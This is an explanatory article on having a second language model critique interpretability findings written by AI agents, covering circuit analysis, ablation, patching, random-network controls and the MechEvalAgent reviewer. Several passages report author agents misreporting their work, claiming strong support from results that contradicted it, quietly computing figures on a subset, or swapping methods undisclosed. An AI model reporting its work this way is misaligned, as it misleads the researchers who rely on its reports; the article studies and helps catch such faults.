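# Using a second language model to critique interpretability findings written by AI agents

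## What is a mechanism report, and what does a second model do with it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the activity inside a network and change parts of it to try to identify which parts produce a given behaviour. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work by hand. AI agents now do some of it and write up their findings. These agents are language models that can run code, read the results and decide what to try next.

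A mechanism report is an AI agent's write-up of an interpretability finding, together with the experiments behind it. Each checkable statement in the report is a mechanism claim, such as the claim that one component copies a name from early in a sentence to the end. The author agent is the model that ran the experiments and wrote the report. A second language model can review the report, and it is called the critic when its task is to find faults.

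### Circuits and the Mary-and-John example

Most mechanism reports are about transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to those numbers, and the running total at a token's position is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at the last word can read from a name near the start, though never from words still to come. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time and transform whatever has collected there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the state after three layers is

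h₃ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + A₃ + M₃

where h₀ is the token's starting list, and A and M are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. Because components only ever add, a researcher can ask how much any single one contributed. After the last layer the model turns the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that carry out one behaviour together.

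One of the best-known circuits is in GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

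A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. Name Mover Heads then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Four other groups of heads support or oppose this process. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so head 9.9, a Name Mover discussed below, is head 9 in layer 9.

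### How researchers test a mechanism claim

The easiest evidence to gather comes from observing the model's internals. An attention pattern shows which earlier words a head reads from. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate state, so that a researcher can read the state as words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, but the model may never use that information. Later layers can overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10.

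Wang and colleagues ran a related test on the Name Movers. They fed name tokens through each head's own weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The average head is the control, which shows what the result would look like if the claim were false and so lets readers judge whether 95% is unusually high.

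Intervening on the model gives stronger evidence. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see how the output changes. Setting the component's output to zero is crude, since other parts of the network may rely on its usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the repeated name's score. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

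Ablation can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Someone who ran only that experiment might conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity on one input with activity from another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one piece of activity with the corresponding piece from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that piece was enough, in that context, to change the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique is also called causal tracing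 and interchange intervention, among other names.

Some newer reports rest on an attribution graph, a map of how the model produced one particular output. To build it, researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce a layer's output using a small number of active features. A feature is a pattern of activity that ideally matches one concept. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a graph whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logit, and whose edges give the direct linear effect of one node on another. The transcoders are imperfect, so the method adds a correction for their errors. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), that correction holds for a single input, so the substitute model matches the original only on that input. A claim about the model's general behaviour therefore needs more than one graph.

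None of these tools settles a question alone, and careful human researchers say so in their reports. Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads whose removal would make their circuit behave differently from the full model, and found some that produced a difference of 3.09, compared with a full-model score of 3.56. They also listed checks on the Duplicate Token Heads that they had skipped for lack of time. Their paper already contains several of the objections a critic might raise.

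### How an author agent writes a report

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an author agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits that people had already studied. The agent received a component, 20 example prompts, and tools for attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. In each round it read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requested new experiments. Once it judged its explanation adequate, it wrote a final claim with a summary of the evidence.

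The agent's work on head 9.9 shows the cycle. The agent saw that, at the end of the sentence, the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything. It proposed three rival explanations. The head might attend to recipients of giving, to names in certain positions, or to whoever was not acting, regardless of the verb. To test these, the agent wrote new prompts with other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and patched the head's activity. It concluded that the head picks out the person who has not acted and promotes that name, and reported that ablating the head lowered the probability of correct predictions by 0.08 to 0.16.

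That much agrees with the published account. Other claims in the same write-up look weaker, though the agent stated them just as confidently. It wrote that the head encodes position and structure, not the name's identity, because patching had failed to transfer particular names. Yet it also reported that the logit lens gave the attended name a probability near 1.0, and Wang and colleagues had found that Name Movers copy names in general. The agent added that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", but had run no experiment to test this.

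Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) made the cycle stricter in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their system, HyVE, must observe, hypothesise and then run a causal test before it moves on. They tried it on small networks that each implement a known program, so they could check its explanations against that program. One network outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. HyVE observed that the first MLP layer gave a very different output for x than for other letters (a distance of about 2.65, against 0.04 to 0.07 among the others), and hypothesised that the layer detects x. It then swapped the layer's output between x and another letter, which produced 97% to 99% of the expected effect, and correctly wrote up the layer as an x detector.

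Requiring the test matters because an agent may otherwise skip it. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without the prescribed steps. It ran a causal intervention in 15 tasks, relied on observation in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in the other 4. Its explanations could still sound plausible, so a reader can't tell from the prose alone whether anyone tested them.

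### Four jobs for a second model

A second model can score a report. Haklay and colleagues gave each of their agent's explanations to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had to match it to one of the descriptions in the original human-written papers. Khan and colleagues had two models grade each explanation against the known answer and kept the lower grade. This kind of scoring needs a reference answer, which doesn't exist for a new finding, and the author couldn't tell from a grade alone what to fix.

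A second model can criticise the report without an answer key. It reads the text, and perhaps the code and data, and raises objections. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that works through checklists for interpretability projects. Among other things, it checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the author justified the main choices.

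The second model can repeat the experiments. In Bai and colleagues' system, a fresh session of the same model reruns the work from the plan and the code, without access to the report, so it cannot copy the conclusions. In one project, about how GPT-2 Small completes acronyms, the author agent reported a correlation of 0.66 and the rerun gave 0.72. The author agent had computed its figure on the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The rerun's figure was better, but the original report still did not accurately describe what the code did.

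Finally, the second model can argue against the report before a judge (the person or model that decides whether a claim stands), perhaps in a debate with another model that defends the report. These jobs overlap in practice, since a critic that can rerun code has better grounds for its objections. But they fail in different ways, because a scorer can be wrong about the reference answer and a debater can win with a bad argument.

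A useful objection has a target, a criticism and evidence. In an example from Bai and colleagues, an author agent tried to rediscover the IOI circuit, and MechEvalAgent objected to the agent's conclusion.

| Part | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| Target | The claim that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis |
| Criticism | The conclusion contradicts the result of the author's own test |
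| Evidence | Run alone, the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's baseline performance |

The negative figure means the isolated circuit slightly favored the wrong name, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit had kept 87%. Anyone can check the objection by finding the number and comparing it with the sentence. The project's human reviewer wrote only that the justification was insufficient, which is fair but leaves the author to work out what was wrong.

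The objection shows that this evidence does not support the hypothesis, though the hypothesis may still be true. GPT-2 Small does have an IOI circuit, and the author agent may have described it well. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of published work, which would explain how it reached a confident conclusion from a failed test.

### Why use a critic, and what could go wrong

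The practical reason for using a second model is the volume of material to review. The experiment by Haklay and colleagues analysed each of 143 components in six circuits three times and produced 6,382 tool calls. A person auditing the resulting claims would have to read much of that record, and careful review of even one project takes an expert hours. Peer review was under strain before agents added to the workload. Bai and colleagues note that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. If a model could find the worst faults first, experts could spend their time on the claims that pass this check.

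Whether this works depends on how accurately the critic identifies faults. It may miss real faults or report false ones that take up as much of an expert's time as real ones.

It also depends on whether the critic's failures are independent of the author's. Suppose an author agent makes 20 false claims, and tests on other reports suggest that the critic misses a quarter of such claims. We would expect it to miss 5. But if the 20 mistakes come from assumptions that the critic shares, it may accept all of them, and we could not have predicted this from its good record on other reports. When both models accept the same false claim, an outsider can't distinguish this false agreement from confirmation.

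*Mechanist* (2026) describes a research system with a separate agent for verifying experiments, but in its four case studies that agent runs on the same model as the agents it checks, Claude Opus 4.7, which is some reason to worry. Using a different company's model only partly helps. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, their author agent, and GPT-5, their scorer, what they knew about the IOI circuit, without giving them any experimental results. Both named head 9.9 as a Name Mover. GPT-5 got some other heads wrong, and the author agent was not merely reciting what it had learned, since its accuracy fell when the researchers scrambled its experimental results heavily enough. Still, the two models had learned from the same literature, and they could have agreed just as readily on a circuit where that literature was mistaken.

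## Which faults should a critic look for in a mechanism report?

A critic's objection is most useful when it names a fault that an experiment could confirm or rule out. A critic can sort these faults into three kinds. An unsupported inference is a conclusion that goes further than the results. A missing control leaves readers unable to judge whether a result is unusual. An untested alternative is a different mechanism that would have produced the same results.

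| Kind of fault | Common case | Experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | The report treats a correlation as a cause | Ablate or patch the component |
| Unsupported inference | The report generalises from a few chosen prompts | Repeat the test on fresh, randomly drawn prompts |
| Missing control | The report ablates one component and no others | Ablate many comparable random components |
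| Missing control | The method might find structure in any network | Run it on a network with random weights |
| Untested alternative | The patch works by a route the model never uses | Patch the whole component, then patch without the inert part |
| Untested alternative | A backup hides what a component does | Ablate the component together with its likely backups |

### Matching the claim to the evidence

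*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. Claims on the lowest rung, association, say that two things occur together. Claims on the next rung, intervention, say that changing one thing changes the other. Claims on the top rung, counterfactual, say that for a particular input, a different internal state would have led to a different output. Evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one.

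Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activity in one layer predicts whether the model will refuse, the report can claim that refusal can be read from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If replacing the layer's activity makes the model refuse more often, the report can claim that intervening there changes refusal on the prompts tested. That result doesn't identify a unique refusal mechanism, and the effect may disappear on new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals). A counterfactual claim would specify which change in activity would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak that succeeded. That claim holds for one run and need not carry over to other prompts.

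Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than in a patient, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one piece of activity altered. They are harder to test when a report states them in human terms, for example that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because nobody knows which change in activity amounts to recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without specially controlled data.

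A critic can often find a mismatch between a report's claims and its evidence by checking the verbs. Evidence of an association is enough to support "predicts", but "changes" requires an intervention, and "computes" or "controls" usually requires more testing than the author agent has done.

### Signals that look like causes

A report may conclude that a component computes the answer because the logit lens can decode the answer from its output. Khan and colleagues show how badly this evidence can mislead. They studied how Meta's Llama-3-8B adds three numbers, using 99 sums that it got right, so accuracy started at 100%.

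| Component | How often the lens put the answer in its top five | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 MLP | 57% | 99% |
| Layer 29 MLP | 39% | 100% |
| Layer 20 MLP | 5% | 74% |

Anyone relying on the lens would have chosen the wrong layer. The layer 31 MLP raised the correct answer's score to 15.7 on average, but it also gave scores of about 15 to the three numbers in the question and about 14.5 to the sums of pairs, so it seems to have raised the scores of plausible numbers in general. A critic could ask for those comparison scores before asking for any ablation.

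Probes have the same weakness. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a sentence's sentiment, from a model's internal activity. In both cases the remedy is to intervene on the component and see whether the output changes.

### Small samples, chosen samples and many tests

Author agents often work from very few examples, like the 20 behind the correlation in the acronym project. If an ablation lowers accuracy by 18 points on 50 prompts, the finding depends on nine prompts. A critic should ask how many prompts there were, who chose them and what happened on the rest. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing on random or complete datasets and reporting the negative cases.

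A subtler fault is choosing a component and measuring its effect on the same prompts. If an agent ranks every head by its effect and reports the effect of the top one, part of that figure is luck. The agent should pick the head on one set of prompts and measure it on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) did this for the IOI task in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using different names, objects, places and sentence templates for the final test. Their search method overfitted when they trained it on only a few names.

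The number of tests matters too. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. If none of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had any role in a task, about seven would pass a test at the usual 5% threshold.

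### Would an untrained network give the same result?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that experiment and argues that the problem is harder in interpretability. Several interpretability methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper cites such results for probes, circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders (which split a model's activity into features).

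In one of its own experiments, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity in each layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had randomised. Probes on every layer of the real model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. This can happen because a random network still passes on a scrambled record of the words it received, and a word like "awful" is a strong clue that a review is negative.

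The test itself is simple. Let B be the number of random networks, and k the number of them that score at least as well as the real one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a cheap check can reach the usual threshold.

This test measures how much the trained layers add, so failing it doesn't show that the information is missing. When the researchers probed for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, because much of the grammar can be predicted from the words alone. In another experiment, they used probes on Pythia-160m, a small research model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's starting lists of numbers for those names already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly and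 were clearly ahead by the end. A report that the model builds a map of the world would be partly right, but it should include how much of the map was there before the first layer.

### Would a random component do the same?

The same reasoning applies to ablation. The following example is invented.

An author agent studies a model that answers questions about where people live. It ablates one attention head, sees accuracy fall by 18 points, and concludes in its report that "this head carries the information" about the city. Someone then ablates 20 randomly chosen heads, one at a time, and accuracy falls by an average of 15 points, with a standard deviation of 6.

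The head's effect is therefore only 3 points larger than average, or half a standard deviation. If the effects of random heads follow a bell curve, about 31% of them, or around six of the 20, would be 18 points or more. The formula above then gives (1 + 6) / (20 + 1), or 0.33, so an effect this large is ordinary for this model.

The 3-point difference should be compared with the spread of individual heads, which has a standard deviation of 6 points. An agent could instead compare it with the standard error, which is 6 divided by the square root of 20, or 1.3, and report the difference as significant because it is more than twice that. But the standard error describes how precisely we know the average for random heads. It shrinks as we test more of them, so with enough heads, even one slightly above average would seem significant.

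A good critic might write this:

> According to the report, the head carries the city information because ablating it lowers accuracy by 18 points. Ablating twenty random heads lowers accuracy by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6, so this drop is not unusual. The result supports only the claim that removing the head lowers accuracy. A test of whether the head carries the city information would use pairs of prompts that differ only in the city and patch the head's output from one to the other, with random heads from the same layer as controls. If the answer changes to match the patched city for this head and not for the others, the objection fails.

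The patching test would be necessary even if ablating the head had lowered the score by 40 points, because the head might do something else that the task needs, such as finding the person's name. The comparison with random heads doesn't show that the head is irrelevant either, since it could carry information about the city while other heads do equally important jobs.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in a model with 144 heads. The five heads with the largest effects on one set of prompts also had much larger effects on a fresh set than 1,000 random draws of heads did (p = 0.001). But when the study compared their effects on the task with their effects on unrelated arithmetic, the five heads were hard to distinguish from random ones (p = 0.078 in the main run and 0.274 in a repeat). The heads were important, but perhaps not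 specifically to that task.

The paper also describes two faults that a critic would find only by checking how the agent made its measurements. The first is ablating a head in the wrong place. An attention layer mixes the outputs of its heads before passing them on, so code that zeroes some numbers after the mixing removes a bit of every head, and the result is little evidence about the head named in the report. The second is measuring a drop in accuracy when the model already gets nearly everything wrong, because no ablation can then lower its accuracy much.

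Sometimes the random control reverses the conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Some of its attention heads appeared to track which genes regulate which others. Ablating the 50 top-ranked "regulatory" heads did not significantly change the model's score on a prediction task (0.704 to 0.701), while ablating 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697. The differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the claim that the regulatory heads matter most.

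Random controls need enough draws to show how much their results vary. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared its chosen heads with five random selections of the same size and reported confidence intervals. Five draws can show a large gap, but under the formula above they can't give a p-value below 1/6, so they can't establish that a modest gap is unusual.

The choice of ablation can matter as much as the choice of heads. In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing heads with their average activity lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, whether the heads were linked to reasoning or belonged to a comparison group. The paper's main results come from setting heads to zero, and it says these show only that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". A critic should not object to that claim, since it is about as much as such an experiment can support.

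### Patches that open a route the model does not use

A patch can produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Makelov and colleagues explain how with a small network that takes a number x and stores three values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second would have an effect, but it is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

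Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a critic patches activity from the second run into the first along the direction that combines the first two values equally, rather than patching a single value. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, which is exactly the output for 5. The patch works even though neither of the values it altered plays any part in the network's normal computation. The first value differed between the two runs, and the patch turned that difference into a change in the second, which had been dormant.

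The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a direction that gives the desired output when patched. They found one in the layer 8 MLP that removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although the original IOI study had found that MLP unimportant. Two checks exposed the fault. Patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, raised the preference by 8%. Also, part of the direction could not affect the output, because the layer's output weights cancel it. Removing that part should have made no difference, but the effect fell to 13.5%. Even when the researchers gave the MLP random weights, they could find a direction with a stronger effect.

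A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model favoured the wrong name. Patching only the part of it that the Name Mover heads can read removed 127.5%, and patching the whole residual stream at that point removed 123.6%.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute how much this matters. They argue that the definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice come from how the researchers trained and evaluated their searches. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the axes makes the illusory direction the real one.

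Patching often creates states that the model would not reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this with three common methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They stress that the harm depends on the claim. An unnatural state may not matter if the claim is only that changing a direction is enough to control the output, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the model normally uses that direction.

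In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models to find out how often a patch succeeds through the wrong route. The routes did nothing on ordinary test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. When they ran DAS on a task of choosing "he" or "she", the more visible kinds of planted route accounted for 81% to 100% of its successes. Measuring how unnatural the patched state looked didn't expose the misleading patches, which were, if anything, closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

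Results from unmodified models were more reassuring, with at most 0.8% of successful standard patches showing signs of relying on an abnormal route. The detector had caught 80% to 94% of the visible planted cases, but it missed nearly all the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its usual range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions, 49 of its 154 successes on a grammar task looked suspicious.

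So a critic has little reason to raise this objection against every patching experiment. The objection is much stronger when an author agent has searched for a direction that gives the right answer and has not patched the whole component as a check.

### Backup heads and duplicate routes

Wang and colleagues showed with their Name Movers that ablating important heads can have little effect when others take over. Khan and colleagues found a deeper chain of backups in Llama-3-8B, where three heads could bring the third number of a sum to the end of the prompt. Ablating the main head lowered accuracy from 100% to 75%. Ablating the second by itself left accuracy at 98%, but ablating it after the main head was gone lowered accuracy from 75% to 41%. With both gone, ablating the third lowered accuracy from 41% to 12%. Testing the second head only in the intact model would have made it look unimportant.

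Duplicate routes also allow two incompatible explanations to pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input is either 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly when B is set to 0, and B alone does the same when A is set to 0. One agent could therefore report that A is the circuit, and another that B is. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the correct answer is that the model uses both.

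A different intervention settles it. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that contains only A. In a large network, the hard part is knowing which intervention will distinguish the candidate explanations.

A critic has to judge how much to conclude from a circuit that passes standard tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits for whether each preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. The circuits that researchers had built into a model came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Careful studies can also disagree. Lan and colleagues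 describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism, and a third that later showed each was partly right.

### How often do agents commit these faults?

Khan and colleagues give direct figures for author agents. They tested HyVE on AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 circuits in small networks that do tasks such as counting or sorting. The circuits have 163 labelled components in total. They left out the IOI task because an agent might recall the published answer.

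HyVE was run with four models. People rated the hypotheses for 17 components from 0 to 2 on how well each followed from the agent's observations and on whether the proposed experiment would test it. The last column covers the full benchmark.

| Model | Hypothesis follows from observations | Experiment tests hypothesis | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
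| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The three stronger models rarely proposed a hypothesis with no basis. More often, they failed to design a test that suited the hypothesis, or to get the test to run. These ratings are rough because only one author scored the hypotheses, and the two people who scored the experiments agreed only modestly.

In the network that tracks the fraction of x's, an agent proposed a test that only partly suited its hypothesis. It hypothesized that an attention head collects information from earlier tokens to work out the fraction, and it planned to ablate the head and see whether the output changed. That would show that the output depends on the head, but not how the head works. The agent's final description said that the head attends mainly to the x's, when it actually attends evenly to all the earlier tokens. Comparing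 the head's attention to x's and to other letters would have caught the mistake.

A critic may overlook a lack of testing when a report's final answer is correct. Claude Code skipped the causal test in about half of its tasks but still identified the overall task 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. Its descriptions of individual components were less accurate.

The clearest example of correlation mistaken for cause comes from the Llama-3-8B study. HyVE had to explain ten components, including four that the researchers had kept as decoys, which gave a strong signal under the logit lens but had almost no effect when ablated. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE got eight components right and two partly right. With GPT-5.4, it got six right, three partly right and one wrong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got seven wrong, often because it treated a signal from the lens or from a token's position as a cause.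 At least three of those seven components were not decoys. Gemini had explained the small networks better than the other three models did.

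## What does an AI critic find in real interpretability projects?

The most direct evidence comes from MechEvalAgent, the critic that Bai and colleagues built for interpretability work. MechEvalAgent and human experts reviewed the same 30 projects with the same checklist. Most of the faults MechEvalAgent reported were missing error bars and code problems. In a few projects it found more serious faults, such as a conclusion that the author agent's own results contradicted.

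### How MechEvalAgent reviews a project

MechEvalAgent needs a project's report, plan (the goal, the hypothesis and the intended method), code and data, along with a walkthrough of how the code runs. If an author agent did the project, MechEvalAgent also receives the instructions that people gave the agent. It can use the plan to detect when an author agent has, without disclosing the change, replaced the intended method with one that gave better results. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so for human-written projects Bai and colleagues took the goals, claims and methods from the accompanying papers.

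Several agents share the review. For coherence, one compares the plan, the results and the conclusions, and another checks that the plan follows the original instructions. For reproducibility, one agent runs the code, another repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and a third compares the repeated results with the original ones and looks for signs that the repeat relied on memorised findings. For generalisability, an agent has up to three tries to find a new model or new data on which the finding still holds.

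The agents answer 23 yes-or-no questions between them.

| Area | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Do the main results come with error bars or a statistical test? |
| Reproducibility | 11 | Does each block of code run? Are the repeated results within 5% of the originals? |
| Generalisability | 3 | Does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model? |

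Fixed questions make it possible to count and compare answers, but the critic has to give a verdict even when the evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues noticed that the critic raised more problems without the checklist, though they didn't measure this. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is.

The whole review runs three times, and an item passes only if all three runs pass it. This rule catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Suppose a single run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time and misses a real fault 40% of the time. If the runs erred independently, the rule would wrongly fail a sound item 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the time and miss a real fault 0.4³, or 6%, of the time. Both effects are smaller in practice because three runs of one model are far from independent, and on most items they gave identical answers for more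 than 90% of projects. The rule also lowered agreement with the experts, from 89.4% under a majority vote of the three runs to between 80.5% and 86.4%, depending on the type of project.

### Thirty projects and 87 known failures

Ten of the projects were replications, in which an author agent received a hypothesis from published work, such as the IOI circuit, and had to test it. Ten investigated open-ended questions with no known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write an exact number of words. The other ten were human researchers' published repositories, including a well-known project on locating and editing facts in GPT models.

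One expert reviewed each project, filling in the same checklist and rerunning the code. A review took 2.2 hours on average, from one hour for a typical replication to 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. The critic usually finished in under 30 minutes on agents' projects and in about an hour on human-written ones.

The critic found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts recorded (77%) and reported 51 others that the experts had not recorded. Its answers agreed with theirs 89.3% of the time on coherence, 80.6% on reproducibility and 81.1% on generalisability.

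The critic found 67 of the 87 failures, which is much better evidence that it can find faults than its agreement rate of above 80%, because most items passed. Thirty projects with around 20 applicable questions each give somewhat more than 600 answers. If each failure is one failed question in one project, a critic that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 86% of the time.

It is harder to tell whether the 51 extra failures are real. The experts rated the critic's verdicts and reasons for correctness and completeness, with averages of 4.7 or higher out of 5, so they evidently thought most of them were sound. But they rated only the first of three runs, and a failure in any run counted, so any extra failure that appeared only in the second or third run was counted without a human rating.

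Many of the extra failures also have little to do with whether a mechanism claim is true. One question is whether a block of code duplicates another. The critic and the experts agreed on this in only 30% to 40% of the 30 projects. Author agents often copied a block to run it on new inputs when they could have written a reusable function, which the critic marked as redundant and the experts didn't. The critic may be right that the code could be tidier, but that doesn't help a reader judge whether a head moves a name.

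The two reviewers overlapped far more in some areas than in others:

| Area | Found by both | Only by the expert | Only by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 66.0% | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| Reproducibility | 35.1% | 9.6% | 55.3% |
| Generalisability | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

Together with the paper's averages per project, these shares imply about 68 failures that only the critic found, more than the headline figure of 51. The paper seems to have counted these failures in two ways, so the exact count deserves little weight. It is clearer that the critic added the most where the work was tedious, such as running every block of code, and the least where both reviewers compared a conclusion with its evidence.

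### Mostly error bars and broken code

The critic found at least one coherence failure in 80% of the 30 projects and at least one reproducibility failure in 93.3%. These figures make the projects sound worse than they were. All 20 of the agents' projects and four of the ten human-written ones failed the question about error bars and statistical tests, and no other project had a coherence failure. Omitting this information is a real weakness, because readers can't judge a difference without knowing how much the results vary, but the remedy is to tell the author agent to report uncertainty.

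Other coherence failures were less common. In 23.3% of projects the work did not match the plan, in 23.3% the author had not justified the main choices or conclusions, and in 6.7% the effects were too small to matter. The average failure rate across the five consistency questions was 27.3%. By subtraction, only about one project in 30 failed the question that asks directly whether the conclusions match the recorded results, although the critic counted some similar contradictions as poor justification.

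Reproducibility failures came mainly from the code. The four code-quality questions had an average failure rate of 60%, compared with 13.3% for the questions about repeating the results. Typical code errors were missing packages, models that failed to load and arrays of the wrong shape. Author agents often fixed these in the next block, so a project could fail a code-quality question even though its final numbers came from working code. A result that another session can't reproduce is a much more serious fault than these errors.

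Only 10% of projects failed on generalisability. All were human-written, and they failed partly because some of their code worked with only one type of model. A project needed only one successful example to pass. The critic sometimes checked only that early layers played a similar role in another model, which the experts considered insufficient. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on an earlier version of the system, Tan (2025) noted that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. A pass on generalisability therefore adds little support to a mechanism claim.

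### Conclusions that the results contradicted

The clearest error the critic caught was in the IOI project, where the author agent claimed strong support from a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance. The critic passed the project on following its plan because the agent had carried out all five planned steps. It failed the project on four other questions, three of them because of the −4.2% result, so the number of failures can exceed the number of separate mistakes.

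The critic didn't have enough evidence to say that the circuit "performs worse than random". As it pointed out itself, the author agent gave no error bars, and without them we can't tell whether −4.2% differs from zero. The critic's main objection still holds, because a circuit that keeps none of the behaviour can't be strong evidence for an account of that behaviour.

In another project, an author agent looked for the circuit that GPT-style models use to recognise unanswerable questions. It ablated its circuit and, as a control, random components. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of the control, but the agent still presented the circuit as important. The critic cited this ratio and added that the agent had not explained how it chose the circuit's size. The human expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

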